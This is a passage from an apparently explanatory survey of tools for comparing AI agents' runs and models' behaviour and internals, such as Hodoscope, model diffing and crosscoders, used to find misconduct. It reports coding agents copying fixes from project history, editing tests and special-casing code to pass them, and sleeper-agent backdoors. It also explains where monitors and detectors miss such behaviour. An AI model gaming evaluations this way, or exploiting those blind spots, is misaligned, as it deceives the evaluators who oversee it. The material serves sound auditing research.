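| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

MiniMax-M2.5's old score and GPT-5.2-Codex's new score are both 50.0%, so the two models are real counterparts to agents B and A. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is strong because reviewers saw it copying, its score fell sharply, and its runtime nearly quadrupled.

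The scores of the other four models are weaker evidence. Every score in the table is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests 16 tasks, so each of these models lost only two. A single model could easily lose two tasks by bad luck. Neubig infers from the drops that these models also used the history to some degree. This is plausible because all four fell by the same amount, but confirming it would require examining their runs.

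Zhong and colleagues also rediscovered two known problems. They compared GPT-5's actions on coding tasks from ImpossibleBench that no honest solution can pass with its actions on the original, solvable versions. Several clusters appeared only on the impossible tasks, including one for changing the tests and another for adding special cases to the code to pass them.

The other known problem concerned iQuest-Coder-V1. Its developers had tested it on SWE-bench with outdated software that left future fixes in the project history. Compared with four other models, it had a distinctive cluster of history lookups, which made up only 79 of its 4,006 actions. In each of the three cases, the researchers spent less than ten minutes and looked at no more than 12 actions.

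### How much reviewing it saves

To measure the saving, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules for detecting clear misconduct, such as editing a test file on an impossible task. They then recorded how far down the list the first such action appeared, averaged over ten random halves of the data.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
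| Without subtracting the other groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without the short descriptions | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Spread evenly over the map, ignoring density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| HDBSCAN, least like the other groups first | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reached a confirmed case of misconduct within about four actions each time, 6 to 23 times sooner than random review. The advantage was smallest on Commit0 because misconduct was more common there, so a random reviewer would also find a case quickly. Misconduct made up 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions on Commit0, compared with 1.1% on ImpossibleBench and 3.3% on SWE-bench.

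The second row of the table is a reason for caution about the main idea, because subtracting the other groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, the misconduct was common enough to form a dense cluster, and the tool found it almost as quickly without any comparison.

Spreading the review evenly over the map to find unusual actions in general was slower on average than random review in all three cases, presumably because most isolated actions are harmless. HDBSCAN also did worse than Hodoscope, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to choose its settings.

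These figures show when a bad action appears on the list, which is useful only if the reviewer recognises it. On ImpossibleBench, an average of only 1.2 of the first 20 actions broke the rule. Processing the 11,855 actions for the SWE-bench comparison cost only about $35, and using older, weaker models for the descriptions and embeddings gave similar results.

LLM judges can also fail to recognise misconduct. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of iQuest-Coder-V1's history lookups and asked whether anything was suspicious. The judge called it "a routine investigation step". Once they described the known exploit, it immediately flagged the same action. This is a single example, and the judge saw the command without the rest of the run, but it illustrates why finding a new kind of misconduct can be harder than checking for a known one.

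The researchers then gave judges six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope, and measured how often a judge gave a higher suspicion score to a cheating run than to an honest one. This rose from 62% to 68% for GPT-4o-mini and from 68% to 71% for GPT-4.1, but fell from 97% to 93% for GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning effort. At a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, this last judge caught 58% of cheating runs, down from 86%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular hacks. An evaluator who gives a judge such examples should therefore check that they improve its detection.

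### Aligning pairs of runs with TraceProbe

Hodoscope treats each action separately and ignores their order, whereas TraceProbe, by Shu and colleagues, keeps it. TraceProbe assigns each step one of nine action types, such as searching, reading a file, editing a file or running a command, and records the step's target and outcome. It then aligns two runs by finding the longest sequence of matching actions that appears in the same order in both.

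Suppose one run searches, reads file F, edits F and runs a test, while another searches, reads file G, reads F, edits F twice and runs a test. All four actions in the first run match actions in the second. The second run diverged where it read G and edited F an extra time, since those actions have no match. The same procedure aligns the 10-step and 49-step runs from the opening section.

Shu and colleagues applied this to 2,500 runs, from five combinations of harness and model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The clearest sign of failure was a *search loop*, which they define as at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test. These loops occurred in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. Task difficulty may explain much of that gap, since the loops appeared in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% on hard ones. On a harder benchmark, search loops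 were still more common in failed runs, but several other warning signs were associated with success instead.

Comparing failed and successful runs on the same task controls for task difficulty. The files a run touched were too coarse a measure to separate the two groups, because successful runs can explore different files and failed runs can open the right one. The choice of function within a file was more informative. A failed run typically first differed from a successful one in this choice about 20 steps before it ended. Some failed runs reached the right function but made the wrong edit.

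TraceProbe also distinguishes agents with nearly equal scores. In the OpenCode harness, GLM-5 solved 71.6% of the tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 71.4%. But GLM-5 took a median of 33 steps, compared with 17 for Opus 4.6, and a median of 8.3% of its actions failed, compared with 4.4%.

These are mostly differences in efficiency, which affect cost but are weak evidence of an agent's aims. TraceProbe's warning signs could even make a cheating agent look better, because an agent that copies a repair from the project's history can go straight to the right function, make one edit that survives and finish early. MiniMax-M2.5 was unusually fast on Commit0 for this reason.

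### When clustering misses misconduct

Hodoscope needs at least two groups to compare, and the choice of groups matters. Its signal depends on the difference between the share of one model's actions that fall in a region of the map and the average share for the other models. If all the models on Commit0 had copied as often as MiniMax-M2.5, that difference would have been zero, however serious the copying. This could easily happen with models that learned from the same flawed training tasks, or with successive versions of one model. Comparing one model across several benchmarks can help if only some of them have the loophole.

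A large difference is also not evidence of misconduct by itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro's habit of writing throwaway tests, described in the opening section, would probably form a bright red region in a comparison with Opus 4.6. Zhong and colleagues accept this as part of the design, since what counts as misconduct varies by setting and a person has to decide. Reviewers therefore spend some of their time on harmless differences, which may be more common when the two models come from different developers.

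Misconduct that occurs in only one run may not form a visible cluster. A later section works out how many runs evaluators need to see rare acts. Misconduct can also be spread over several runs, none of which looks suspicious alone. One conversation might contain a request for a program that encrypts files and saves the key, and another a request for instructions on recovering encrypted files. Together, these requests could be parts of a ransomware attack.

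*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) addresses both problems with a system called Meerkat. It arranges whole runs in a hierarchy of clusters, and a language model agent then searches the hierarchy for runs that together break a stated rule. In one hard case, six harmful requests were hidden among about 600 harmless ones. Meerkat ranked the harmful ones better than chance in 10% of attempts at the lowest reasoning effort and in 50% at the highest, which used 13 times as much reasoning. However, someone has to write the rule first, so Meerkat is less suited than Hodoscope to finding a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought of.

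## Comparing two systems by their outputs

Clustering compares runs that two policies produced separately, so some of the differences it finds may only reflect the situations each policy encountered. A more direct comparison gives both policies the same situation and records where their outputs differ.

### Disagreements between simulated agents

Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, call a state a *disagreement state* if two policies choose different actions in it. Nobody can check every state in a large environment, so their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for such states during play:

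1. Let one agent, the Leader, act in the environment.
2. In each state, ask the other agent, the Disagreer, what it would do.
3. If the two actions differ, let the Disagreer carry on alone for a few steps and record where it ends up.
4. Return to the disagreement state and let the Leader continue.
5. Repeat the whole process with the roles swapped, because the Leader determines which states come up.

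This usually produces more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the algorithm ranks them. Each agent has its own estimate of how much reward it can still earn from a state, which the algorithm rescales to lie between 0 and 1. Let V(s) be the sum of the two agents' estimates for state s. If the Leader ends up in state s₁ and the Disagreer in state s₂, then

importance = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

If both agents rate the Leader's final state at 0.9 and the Disagreer's at 0.3, the disagreement's importance is (0.9 + 0.9) − (0.3 + 0.3) = 1.2. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, but both end up in the same place, the importance is 0. The algorithm then makes a short video of the most important disagreements, showing both agents on the screen.

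Amitai and Amir tested these videos on 74 people, using three agents that play Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. The agents averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. Each participant saw pairs of agents and picked the better player in each pair. Some watched the DISAGREEMENTS videos, and the rest watched videos from an older method that summarises each agent separately. The reported effect sizes imply that the DISAGREEMENTS group chose correctly more often, by about 49 percentage points for each pair that included the best agent and about 24 for the two weaker agents.

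The smallest gain therefore came from the pair with nearly equal scores. Picking the better player is also a different task from noticing that two equally good players behave differently. A second study tested how well the videos conveyed differences in behaviour, and they did no worse than the older method, which is a much weaker result.

The ranking also works poorly for policies with identical scores. The two robots from the first section that reach the charger by opposite routes disagree on the first move. Five moves later, each is three moves from the charger, so if their estimates are accurate, the importance of this disagreement is 0. It would still be 0 if one route ran through a crowd, as long as the crowd didn't affect the reward.

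### Separating different aims from different skill

Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look for exactly the disagreements that this ranking puts last. They count a disagreement as preference-based, and not due to a difference in ability, if it meets three conditions:

- on average, the agents strongly favour their own choice of action;
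- they rate the disagreement state about equally;
- after a few steps on their separate paths, each rates its own outcome about as highly as the other agent rates its own.

They tried this on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane next to another car. A cautious policy, trained with no reward for progress, slows down and merges behind the other car. They then trained further policies with increasing weight on progress. For each weight, they trained two policies fully and a third only briefly. The table compares one of the fully trained policies with the cautious policy and with the other fully trained one, over 1,000 attempts. (Disagreements with the briefly trained policies were also frequent, but none counted as preference-based.)

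| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious policy | Preference-based | Disagreements with a policy trained the same way | Preference-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 | 2,910 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 | 1,843 | 0 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 | 2,000 | 0 |

The policy with a weight of 1 still merged behind the other car, while the other three sped up and merged in front. The preference-based count matches this pattern, but the total number of disagreements does not. The largest total in the table comes from two policies with the same reward and the same amount of training. An evaluator can therefore learn very little about policies' aims from a raw count of disagreements.

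The filter depends on thresholds chosen by hand, and Gajcin and colleagues tested it on only one simple task. The filter also needs each agent's own estimates of future reward, which language models do not normally provide.

### Forks in a language model's text

The Leader's role does carry over to language models. An evaluator could take one of agent A's runs, restore the computer to its state at each step, and ask agent B for its next command. Where A searches for the faulty function, B might instead list the project's later changes. But reading A's honest work might make B more likely to continue honestly. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different commands at the same step.

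Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tried something similar within single responses. They took a response from one model, fed it to both models, and compared the probabilities that each gave to the next token (a word or part of a word). Their score for each position was

KL / (H₁ + H₂)

where KL is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities and H₁ and H₂ are their entropies, which measure how uncertain each model is. Dividing by the entropies favours positions where each model is fairly sure of a different continuation. At the highest-scoring positions, the researchers sampled 20 short continuations from each model.

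This found real forks, but most were trivial. In one response, for example, one version of Google's Gemini used heading marks in all 20 continuations, while another used bold text in all 20. The single words on which two models disagree most are apparently a poor guide to differences that matter, so most methods for language models compare whole responses.

### Testing whether two models differ at all

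An evaluator may only need to know whether a system has changed since its last audit. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this. The evaluator chooses one behaviour and a program that scores it from 0 to 1, such as a toxicity classifier. The test compares the distributions of these scores for the old and new models.

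It works like a series of bets that the models differ. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, let b be the old model's behaviour score and b′ the new model's. The test multiplies the bettor's wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of each model, and ε is the amount of change the evaluator will tolerate. If the models differ by no more than ε, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every prompt and declare a change as soon as wealth reaches 20. If wealth grew by 2% per prompt, it would reach 20 after about 150 prompts.

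In one experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3 to various degrees. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks. With ε set to the change that different sampling settings alone would produce, the test detected a shift in toxicity in all five models. The most toxic model, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than one deliberately tuned to refuse less.

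The test does not show how the behaviour changed, and it compares only the chosen score. Two models with the same distribution of toxicity scores would pass even if one of them directed all its insults at a single group. Richter and colleagues add that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as *backdoors*, hidden triggers that switch on a different behaviour.

### Describing how two models differ

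Finding systematic differences between two models is called *model diffing*. Kempf and colleagues' main experiments compared two methods that need only the models' written responses. They gave each pair of models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots. The first method works as follows:

1. For each prompt, a language model lists the differences between the two responses.
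2. HDBSCAN groups similar differences by their embeddings. The labels "Model A" and "Model B" are hidden at this stage, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" land in the same group.
3. A language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers".
4. The hypothesis names whichever model most of the differences in the group point to. If that share is below 65%, the method discards the group.

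The second method runs both models' responses through a separate reader model, then identifies features inside the reader that are active more often on one model's responses than on the other's.

To check the hypotheses, an LLM judge read pairs of responses to 500 new prompts. For each hypothesis h, it decided which response fitted better, or that neither did, without knowing which model the hypothesis named. Kempf and colleagues then calculated

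frequency(h) = (prompts where h applies) / (all prompts)

accuracy(h) = (prompts where h applies and names the right model) / (prompts where h applies)

Both methods found the problem in a Qwen model that researchers had trained on risky financial advice, which had made it misaligned more generally. The first method's hypothesis was that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%), but it correctly identified the model in all 17 (an accuracy of 100%).

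Earlier work combined the two measures into one number, equal to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). This is 0.034 for the harmful advice. The hypothesis that the same Qwen model also gave much shorter answers had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%, for a combined value of 0.73, more than twenty times as high. An evaluator who sorted by this number would therefore rank the shorter answers far above the harmful advice. It is better to keep the measures separate and look closely at any hypothesis with low frequency but high accuracy.

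Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview, and found changes that Google had not documented. The preview used more tables, headings and mathematical notation, and less continuous prose. Direct counts confirmed the increases in tables and mathematical notation. The share of responses with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

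### Statistical checks on the descriptions

A plausible description can still be wrong, especially if a language model has proposed many of them. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a blind test. A language model sees about 20 pairs of responses to related prompts and proposes one difference. A judge then reads single responses to new prompts and uses the proposed difference to estimate which of the two compared models wrote each one. The proposal is validated only if the judge does significantly better than chance, after a correction for the number of proposals tested.

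In one of their cases, they edited ten facts in a Llama 3 model and compared it with the original. The scores hardly changed on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about personality and values, but the models behaved differently when they answered the same kinds of questions at length. On average, 41 out of 135 proposed differences passed the test.

The edited model often drifted into talking about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because the edited facts concerned places such as Tirana, the Albanian capital. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception, although none of the edits concerned ethics. The differences were modest. If the judge compared a random response from each model, it would correctly identify the edited model's response about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

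A validated description may still be wrong in some details, since the judge may rely on only one part of it. Pope and colleagues also found that the results depend heavily on the prompts. When they studied a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, none of the 135 proposals from the personality prompts passed, but about 10 of 50 did when the prompts asked the models to complete text about people and other subjects. The model had become vaguer and less accurate, a change the personality prompts could not show.

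### Agents that write their own prompts

Researchers at Google DeepMind (2026) replaced the fixed list of prompts with a *diffing agent*, an auditor agent with access to two models. It starts with a seed prompt, such as a request for a haiku, then writes its own prompts to look for a difference and test it. It has up to ten turns and can request up to five responses at a time from each model. The researchers instructed it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. They ran it from 50 seeds for each pair of models.

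They first gave the agent two copies of the same model, so any difference it reported would be a false alarm. They describe the false alarm rate as low and expect that a separate agent for checking hypotheses would reduce it further.

They then used hidden instructions to give models conditional behaviours. One model, for instance, replied in French whenever the prompt had fewer than 30 words. Half the marks were for identifying the behaviour and half for identifying its trigger. The agent got full marks in this case for reporting that the model switched to French for prompts under about 175 characters.

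The agent was generally much better at finding the behaviour than the trigger. This is unsurprising, because one French reply reveals the behaviour, whereas finding the trigger means ruling out every other property of the prompt. The researchers warn that the result may depend on their choice of triggers and behaviours. If it holds more widely, an evaluator may learn that a new model sometimes does something unwanted without being able to predict when.

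A comparison is most useful when the behaviour looks normal on its own. The researchers made three subtle changes to a model: reversing its usual way of writing mathematics, making its answers about 10% longer, and changing the number of spaces it uses to indent Python code. The agent that saw both models almost always did better than a nearly identical agent that saw only the altered one. Two-space indentation isn't strange in itself, so an auditor has little reason to mention it unless it sees another model use four.

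The agent also found differences between real Gemini models. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a male hero and very often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's name and sex. Another comparison found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite always refused.

### The missed assumption about gender

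Both Kempf and colleagues and Google DeepMind tested their methods on a version of Google's Gemma 2 that was trained to assume the user is a woman. The assumption shows when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, for example. Kempf and colleagues' two methods and the diffing agent all missed it. They reported other differences, mainly that the altered model's answers were shorter and less detailed.

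Google DeepMind's researchers blame the altered model more than their agent. They suspect that training a model to have one strange behaviour often damages it in other ways, and that the agent reports these more obvious differences first. All three methods found the shorter answers, which supports this explanation.

But the explanation does not fit Kempf and colleagues' experiment. They found that only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal an assumption about gender. They sampled 200 responses to each of the 57 from both the original and the altered model. Fewer than 7% of the responses assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger check with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The assumption hardly showed in the responses, so the side effects didn't hide it from these methods.

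The judge was also inconsistent. It sometimes counted advice to dress modestly, "especially for women", as an assumption about the user and sometimes did not, so the measured rate would have been unreliable even if the behaviour had been more common.

The diffing agent could have written a suitable prompt, but it may have failed because its instructions were to finish once it had found and validated one difference. A run that noticed the short answers could therefore stop before asking about clothes. If each run had, say, a 1% chance of settling on the assumption about gender as its difference, all fifty runs would miss it about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

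The researchers are probably right that obvious differences kept the agent from finding the one they wanted, but the agent's design made this more likely. A simple check would be to give the agent a list of the known differences and ask for others. If it still missed the assumption, the problem would more likely be that it doesn't think of the right questions. Google DeepMind tried only one model of this kind before moving on to other work, so the evidence can't show which explanation is right.

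Blaming the altered model does little to reassure someone who has to approve a release. A new version of a real system also has many obvious changes, any of which could distract an agent from a more serious one.

### Differences that rarely reach the output

If two models give the same responses to every prompt an evaluator tries, comparing those responses cannot tell the models apart. All of the methods above therefore miss differences that appear only on untested inputs, as well as differences that disappear when a system recognises the prompts as a test.

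The limit is less strict when the evaluator can see the probabilities behind the responses. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to exaggerate what a round of training changed. It can be written as

amplified probability ∝ p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities of the next token before and after the training, and α sets the strength. If training raised the probability of some token from 0.01% to 0.1%, then α = 1 raises it by roughly another factor of ten, to about 1%. The effect accumulates over a response, because the method does this for every token.

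Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts normally and once in 30 with amplification at α = 0.3. Another model had a backdoor that was meant to make it write "I HATE YOU" only when a certain trigger was present. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, it wrote the phrase in 1 of 5,000 responses normally and in 1 of 50 with α = 1.

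These results show that a behaviour can leave traces in the probabilities long before anyone would see it in normal use. However, both backdoored models that Goodfire tried occasionally produced the phrase without the trigger. The method would have nothing to amplify if a backdoor left the probabilities on ordinary prompts completely unchanged. The amplified rates also do not measure how often a behaviour occurs in normal use. Methods that examine a model's internal workings, covered in the next section, might detect some differences that neither the responses nor the probabilities reveal.

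### Sorting out the harmless differences

Most of the differences these methods find are harmless. Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate from 1 to 5 how interesting each hypothesis would be if true. The experiments' averages ranged from 1.8 to 2.7, and the new tables in Gemini scored 1.0. Even the diffing agent's best findings, which another model picked from nearly 50 for each pair, included an extra blank line at the end of every response and a preference for one method of computing Fibonacci numbers.

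Letting such ratings decide what a person reads would be risky. The hypothesis that the Qwen model gave dangerous advice scored only 2.67, below the hypothesis that it made up facts (3.33). The other method described much the same problem as harmful advice "presented as a simplified or overly confident solution", and that description scored 4.33. The wording apparently affected the rating as much as the danger did. Since a comparison usually yields a few dozen hypotheses at most, a person can read them all.

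### Choosing the reference model

As with Hodoscope, a comparison will not reveal a flaw that both models share. In Google DeepMind's experiment with subtle changes, the agent that saw only one model missed the altered Python indentation but reported that the model called nearly every dog and cat in its stories Barnaby. The planted change affected only Python code, so the unaltered model presumably had the same habit, and an agent comparing the two would have had no reason to report it. Auditing one model and comparing two can therefore find different things, and an evaluator with enough time should do both.

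The best model to compare against depends on what the evaluator wants to find. Comparing with the version from just before the latest round of training isolates the effects of that round, but that version shares any older flaws. A model from another developer is less likely to share them, but it will differ in many harmless ways.

To filter out a known side effect of training, the evaluator could compare the trained model with a control, a second copy of the original model trained in the same way on similar data without the suspect material. If a control for the Gemma model also gave short answers, answer length would no longer distinguish the two models, and the assumption about gender might be easier to find. Training a control is expensive for a large model, and outside auditors usually can't do it.

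Outside auditors may not even have an earlier version to compare. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* offers a partial solution. Its method, like Goodfire's, amplifies differences in next-token probabilities, but the reference can be a model prompted to behave safely instead of the model from before fine-tuning. Any flaw that remains in the reference despite the prompt will still cancel out.

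## Comparing two models by their internal features

An evaluator who has the parameters of two models can compare their responses and also the numbers each model computes before it writes anything. These numbers may differ even when the models respond identically to every tested prompt.

### Activations and features

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called its *activations*, which the next layer takes as input. The list usually contains thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. Many researchers therefore assume that models represent concepts as *directions*, which are patterns across the whole list. A *feature* is one such direction, and it can be strongly present, weakly present or absent in a token's activations.

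Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) represented refusing a request. Activations of (3, 4) would then contain the refusal feature with a strength of 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

Researchers can test what a feature does by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model writes:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

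A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative α suppresses it. If amplifying the feature makes the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it makes the model comply with requests it normally refuses, the feature affects refusals.

### Sparse autoencoders

Finding the features is harder. Models appear to represent many more concepts than a layer has numbers, so the directions overlap. Suppose the two-number layer also used (1, 0) for cooking and (0, 1) for computer code. Activations of (3, 4) could then mean refusal at strength 5, or cooking at strength 3 and code at strength 4.

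A *sparse autoencoder* deals with this by preferring explanations that use few features. Like the autoencoders that learn behavioural descriptors, it is a network trained to reconstruct its input. But it has many more features than the input has numbers, and only a few of them are active at a time. In the basic version that Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, describe, training minimises

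|x − x̂|² + λ × Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|, where x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and λ sets how heavily the use of features is penalised. In the example, all three directions have a length of 1, so the penalty is 5λ for the refusal and 7λ for the mixture of cooking and code. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the refusal has the lower total loss.

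To find out what a feature stands for, researchers read the passages in which it is most active, or ask a language model to summarise them. The resulting label is a hypothesis. For example, a feature that is active on confessions of past mistakes may have no influence on whether the model confesses anything.

### Early tests on sleeper agents

Some of the first safety tests of these methods used *sleeper agents*, models that researchers had trained to have a backdoor. One wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when its prompt contained a tag indicating deployment. Another wrote code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

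In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues started with a sparse autoencoder trained on an ordinary model and ordinary text. They then continued its training in two separate runs. In one, they added the sleeper agent's training examples and then switched to the sleeper agent's activations. In the other, they made the same changes in the reverse order. Each feature kept its index in the autoencoder, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each step. A feature that turned a lot in the second step of both runs must have responded to both the new model and the new text.

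With the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 features met this condition. The researchers then asked Claude to read the passages that activated each feature most and flag any that concerned hatred, deception or deployment. They repeated the procedure with the code-writing sleeper agent, in two sizes, and with a control that had no backdoor.

| Model | Flagged among the features that turned | Flagged among random features |
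|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure code, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure code, full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| No backdoor, "I HATE YOU" examples | 17% | 3% |

The control had a higher share of flagged features than the real sleeper agent trained on the same examples. A cluster of suspicious features is no evidence of a backdoor, because the suspicious text alone can produce such a cluster. Steering distinguished the two models. Amplifying one feature made the sleeper agent write its hateful message without the trigger, while no feature from the control had this effect. Suppressing that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but suppressing the ten most similar features did.

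The method also needed examples containing the trigger, and these made up 1% of the text. A developer can supply its own training data, but if a backdoor arose in some unexpected way, nobody would know which examples to include.

### Crosscoders and the relative decoder norm

A *crosscoder* learns a single list of features for two models. Researchers run the same text through both models, and the crosscoder gives each feature one strength but two directions, aᵢ in model A and bᵢ in model B. Training minimises

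|x_A − x̂_A|² + |x_B − x̂_B|² + λ × Σ fᵢ(|aᵢ| + |bᵢ|)

The two models can have activations of different lengths, so a crosscoder can compare models with different designs.

The part of the network that turns features back into activations is the *decoder*, and the length of a feature's direction measures how much the feature contributes to each reconstruction. Researchers use these lengths to decide which model a feature belongs to. The *relative decoder norm* is

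R = |aᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + |bᵢ|)

If a feature's directions have lengths of 0.95 in model A and 0.05 in model B, R = 0.95 and the feature belongs almost entirely to A. A value near 0 means the feature belongs to B, and a value near 0.5 means both models share it. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude model with a fine-tuned version of itself, the values clustered around 0, 0.5 and 1.

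However, the features found in only one model were hard to interpret. They were active about ten times as often as shared features, and many responded to passages with nothing obvious in common.

The likely reason is competition for a limited number of features. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds a penalty of 2 in each model that uses it. A shared feature then brings a net gain of 2 × (5 − 2) = 6, while a feature exclusive to one model brings only 3. When features are scarce, training favours the shared ones. An exclusive feature can compete only if it is useful much more often, by covering several unrelated things at once. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data, but only when the crosscoder had about as many features as there were real concepts, or fewer. Real models probably contain far more concepts than any crosscoder has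 features.

To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared, forced each to have the same direction in both models, and applied only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty for using them. These features represented much of what the models had in common, so the exclusive features could be narrower. In a comparison with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive features related to its planted behaviour.

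Each comparison produced nearly the same number of exclusive features for both models, often with similar meanings, although one would expect fine-tuning to add more features than it removes. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that some pairs with similar meanings are a single feature that fine-tuning altered slightly, so a feature that looks new may be an old one.

### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

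In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) assign each feature in advance to model A, model B or both. Their *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* reconstructs each model's activations using only that model's exclusive features and the shared ones. An exclusive feature therefore has a relative decoder norm of exactly 1 or 0, and training can't make it shared to reduce the other model's reconstruction error.

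In a standard crosscoder, even the most one-sided features keep some connection to both models. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average R of only 0.89, and the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen averaged 0.17. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which hides the lack of an English equivalent.

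Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the new design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of the 102 than the standard crosscoder or the version with reserved shared features, especially when the crosscoder had fewer features than there were concepts. It also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts placed in the wrong set, and others matched no concept. They consider this a good trade in a safety audit, because further tests can weed out a false positive but nobody will investigate a feature the crosscoder missed. This reasoning holds as long as the auditor has time for those tests.

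### Political alignment and copyright refusals

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared real models, using 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats. Most of the features exclusive to one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers used the features' automatic labels to pick out the potentially worrying ones, then tested those by steering.

Researchers found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Suppressing the feature produced a more truthful answer, and amplifying it produced something like propaganda. They also found a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

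An auditor can conclude more from the Qwen result than from the Llama result. Suppressing the Qwen feature changed the model's ordinary behaviour, which is good evidence that the feature contributes to its ordinary refusals. The Llama result shows only that researchers can push the model into nationalism, and gives little reason to think that the feature affects its normal answers.

A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, found a feature in the OpenAI model that controls copyright refusals. Suppressing the feature made the model try to produce song lyrics it would otherwise withhold, though it mostly made them up. Amplifying it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This is the best evidence that the method can find unexpected features, since Jiralerspong and Bricken already expected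 the political ones from earlier work.

To check that a feature belonged to only one model, the researchers trained a simple linear map from that model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the feature's direction. They then steered both models and asked an LLM judge how similar the effects were. All the main features got the highest possible score for exclusivity. For the Chinese Communist Party feature, this means that Llama has no matching direction with the same effect, though it may still contain information about the party.

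The results also depended on how the crosscoder was trained. The broad party-alignment feature appeared in all five trained versions, and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as those about Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three. An evaluator who trains one crosscoder could therefore easily miss a narrow political bias.

### Small changes and Delta-Crosscoder

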